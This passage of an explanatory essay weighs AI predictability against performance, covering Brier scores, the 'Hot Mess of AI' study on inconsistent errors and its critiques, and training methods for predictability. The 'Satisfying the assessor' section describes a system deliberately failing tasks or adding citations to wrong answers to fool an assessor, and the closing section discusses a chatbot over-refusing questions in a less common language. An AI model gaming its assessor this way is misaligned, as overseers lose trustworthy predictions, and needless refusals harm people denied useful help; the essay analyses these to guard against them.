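| €20 | €5.20 | €7.00 | €8.80 |
| €100 | €5.20 | −€1.00 | €5.60 |
| €10,000 | €5.20 | −€991.00 | €5.20 |

The break-even point also depends on the other figures. It rises from €38 to €70 if a refused trip costs €10 because there is no bus, and to about €48,000 if a refusal still costs €2 but the erratic car succeeds on 99.99% of trips. Very high performance can therefore make up for unpredictability unless failures are disastrous.

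Neither predictability nor performance deserves priority in general. Someone who uses a chatbot to suggest titles for a story can put performance first, because a bad suggestion wastes only a few seconds. A hospital that uses AI to set drug doses has much more reason to choose the predictable system. The weaker claim, that people should prefer the more predictable of two equally successful systems, is much easier to defend, because an owner can ignore a forecast that isn't useful. However, an opponent may be able to predict the system too.

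### Do stronger systems become more predictable?

If better performance made systems more predictable, developers would not have to choose between performance and predictability. In one sense it must, because the Brier score of a constant forecast shrinks towards zero as the success rate approaches 100%, even if nobody gets better at identifying the remaining failures.

This seems to explain why the small assessor's Brier score was better for the largest version of GPT-3 than for the smallest. The largest version was also more accurate, and for both versions the assessor's error was about 58% of the error of a constant forecast. The comparison is rough because the accuracies are averages over prompts with different numbers of worked examples.

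A higher success rate doesn't by itself raise AUROC. Zhou and colleagues report that the AUROC of assessors based on ADeLe's ratings rises from 0.785 for the smallest Llama model to 0.870 for the largest. It also rises with size, from 0.781 to 0.841, across four reasoning models derived from DeepSeek-R1. However, it is lower for o1 than for the less accurate GPT-4o. Stronger models are often, but not always, easier to predict by this measure. Some of the gain may come from the assessors telling easy tasks from hard ones.

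### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, investigated whether AI models fail in the same way each time. They gave each question to the same model at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}$$

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. The study defines "error-incoherence" as variance divided by error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and close to 1 if its answers vary but are right on average.

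To see how error-incoherence relates to predictability, suppose a model gives the right answer with probability $p$ and otherwise always gives the same wrong one. In the Brier-score version of the measure, the error is $2(1-p)$, the squared bias is $2(1-p)^2$ and the variance is $2p(1-p)$. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error, which is $p$. A model that gets the question wrong in three of 30 attempts therefore has an error-incoherence of 90%.

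The variance is twice $p(1-p)$, which is the best Brier score anyone can expect from the question alone when predicting whether the model will get it right. Variance therefore limits how well people can predict a single attempt. A model that always gets the question wrong has no variance, so a good enough predictor could foresee every failure.

The study tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on exam questions, 500 software tasks and questions about safety, such as how the model would react to being disconnected. In every setting, errors became less consistent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Difficulty alone doesn't explain this, because when Hägele and colleagues divided the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half, accuracy was similar but the longer half was much less consistent. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions,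 variance rose with the length of reasoning both in absolute terms and as a share of the error. The outcome of a single attempt may therefore be harder to predict on long tasks.

The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest ones their errors became, if anything, less consistent. In another experiment, small networks with 47,000 to 5 million parameters learned to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, bias fell much faster than variance. In a survey for the same study, five people ranked 60 AI models, animals, people and organisations by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent, but the survey measured the opinions of 11 people rather than AI errors.

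Averaging several answers reduces inconsistent errors. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged up to 32 at a time. As expected, averaging ten answers cuts the variance to a tenth and leaves the bias unchanged. If the squared bias is 0.1 and the variance is 0.3, the total error falls from 0.40 to 0.13, and the error-incoherence from 75% to 23%. Performance and predictability then improve together, but the model has to run ten times. This doesn't work for an agent whose actions are irreversible, such as deleting a database, because the agent can't repeat the action and average the results.

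Based on these results, Hägele and colleagues expect future AI failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They imagine an AI system that tries to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

### Objections to the study

RobertM makes the most detailed criticism in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. RobertM points out that larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones in most of the experiments. With Google's Gemma 3 models, for example, error-incoherence fell with size in four of five groups of questions. RobertM also objects to measuring variance's share of the error instead of its amount. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 hardly ever makes a mistake but counts as almost completely incoherent. We can't conclude that such a model would be unable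 to pursue a harmful goal.

In replies to *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, members of the research team agreed that parts of their blog post were sloppy and revised it. One suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what they had measured. They defended the paper itself, saying the link between longer reasoning and less coherent errors is very robust. They claim only that greater intelligence doesn't consistently make errors more coherent.

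*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions even the link between longer reasoning and inconsistency. On many questions, a long argument can make more of the possible answers look plausible than a short one, so the pattern may come from the questions rather than the models. The cause matters less for predicting errors than for explaining them, because an inconsistent model is hard to predict either way.

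Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, warns that a model can give consistent answers while drifting steadily away from the truth. Testers can detect this drift by measuring bias, but only if they know the right answers. Otherwise, an assessor trained on their verdicts will miss it too.

The study used models from the summer of 2025, so its figures may not apply to current ones. Its account of errors still suggests two jobs for developers: making errors more consistent, so that a predictor has something to learn, and helping users recognise the consistent errors that remain.

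### Building predictability in

One proposal is to penalise errors on easy tasks more heavily during training. Suppose further training can remove either ten errors on hard questions or five on easy ones. If all errors count equally, removing the ten hard ones is better. If an easy error counts three times as much as a hard one, removing the five easy ones is better, because they count as fifteen. The model then makes five more errors in total than if the hard ones had been removed, but people who expect it to handle easy questions are wrong less often. Zhou and colleagues describe this penalty as a way to bring errors closer to what people expect, but give no results for it.

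Developers can also train a model to decline questions that are beyond its abilities. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses three, and declining earns nothing. A model with probability $p$ of being right can expect $p - 3(1-p) = 4p - 3$ points from answering, so it should answer only if $p$ is above 75%. If wrong answers lost no points, it should always guess. In 2023, Hanning Zhang and colleagues used a method called R-Tuning to teach language models to express uncertainty about questions outside their knowledge. Zhou and colleagues propose using people's expectations to decide when a model should decline.

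Some researchers have trained neural networks to predict their own internal states while learning their main task. Zhou and colleagues report that this made the networks simpler and more efficient, and think it may make them more predictable. But their own example of the program that sends every complaint to department 4 shows that simplicity is not enough for predictability. Someone would still have to measure whether this training makes the networks' mistakes easier to predict.

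Another suggestion is to adjust a model's internal activity so that a particular assessor can predict the model better. Researchers can already identify and change some of the features a model represents internally, but using such changes to improve predictability is still only an idea.

### Satisfying the assessor

Training a system to be easier for an assessor to predict could make it perform worse. Suppose the system succeeds on 60% of one half of its tasks and 40% of the other half, and the assessor knows these rates. The system's overall success rate is 50%, and the assessor's Brier score is 0.24. If the system starts deliberately failing every task in the second half, the assessor can predict those failures perfectly. The assessor's average score improves to 0.12, but the system's success rate falls to 30%. Developers who reward predictability therefore also have to reward success or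 set a minimum success rate.

If an assessor reads finished answers and has learned that correct ones usually cite sources, a system trained to score well with it may add citations to wrong answers. The predicted success rate will then rise without any change in the true rate. Developers can check for this by comparing the predictions with real results, or with the predictions of a second assessor that they never use in training.

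### When opponents can predict failures too

Predictable failures can also help an opponent. Suppose a security robot misses intruders on 10% of nights. If these failures are random, a burglar has a 10% chance of getting past it on any night. If the robot fails only in fog, a burglar who knows this can wait for a foggy night and raise the chance to 100%. The owner can hire a guard whenever fog is forecast, which would make the building safer than it was with the robot that failed at random. Predictability is harmful here only if the burglar learns about the weakness before the owner does, or if the owner can't do anything about it.

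In some contests, the behaviour itself has to be unpredictable. A program that always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors will lose every round to an opponent who notices, while one that chooses at random can't lose on average. Knowing about the first program's weakness helps its owner only if the owner can change how it plays.

### Who loses when a system refuses?

The calculation for the two cars gives every refused trip the same weight, but refusals may affect some people much more than others. A car that refuses to drive in fog may leave someone in a foggy valley without transport for weeks, though someone in a sunny city may never notice.

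The same can happen with a medical chatbot that answers only when its predicted chance of being right is at least 90%. Suppose the prediction is 95% for questions in English and 80% for questions in a less common language. The chatbot then answers every question in English and none in the other language. Speakers of that language avoid wrong advice in one case out of five but miss good advice in the other four. Refusing may be right if they can easily see a doctor, but it may do more harm than good if the nearest one is a day's journey away.
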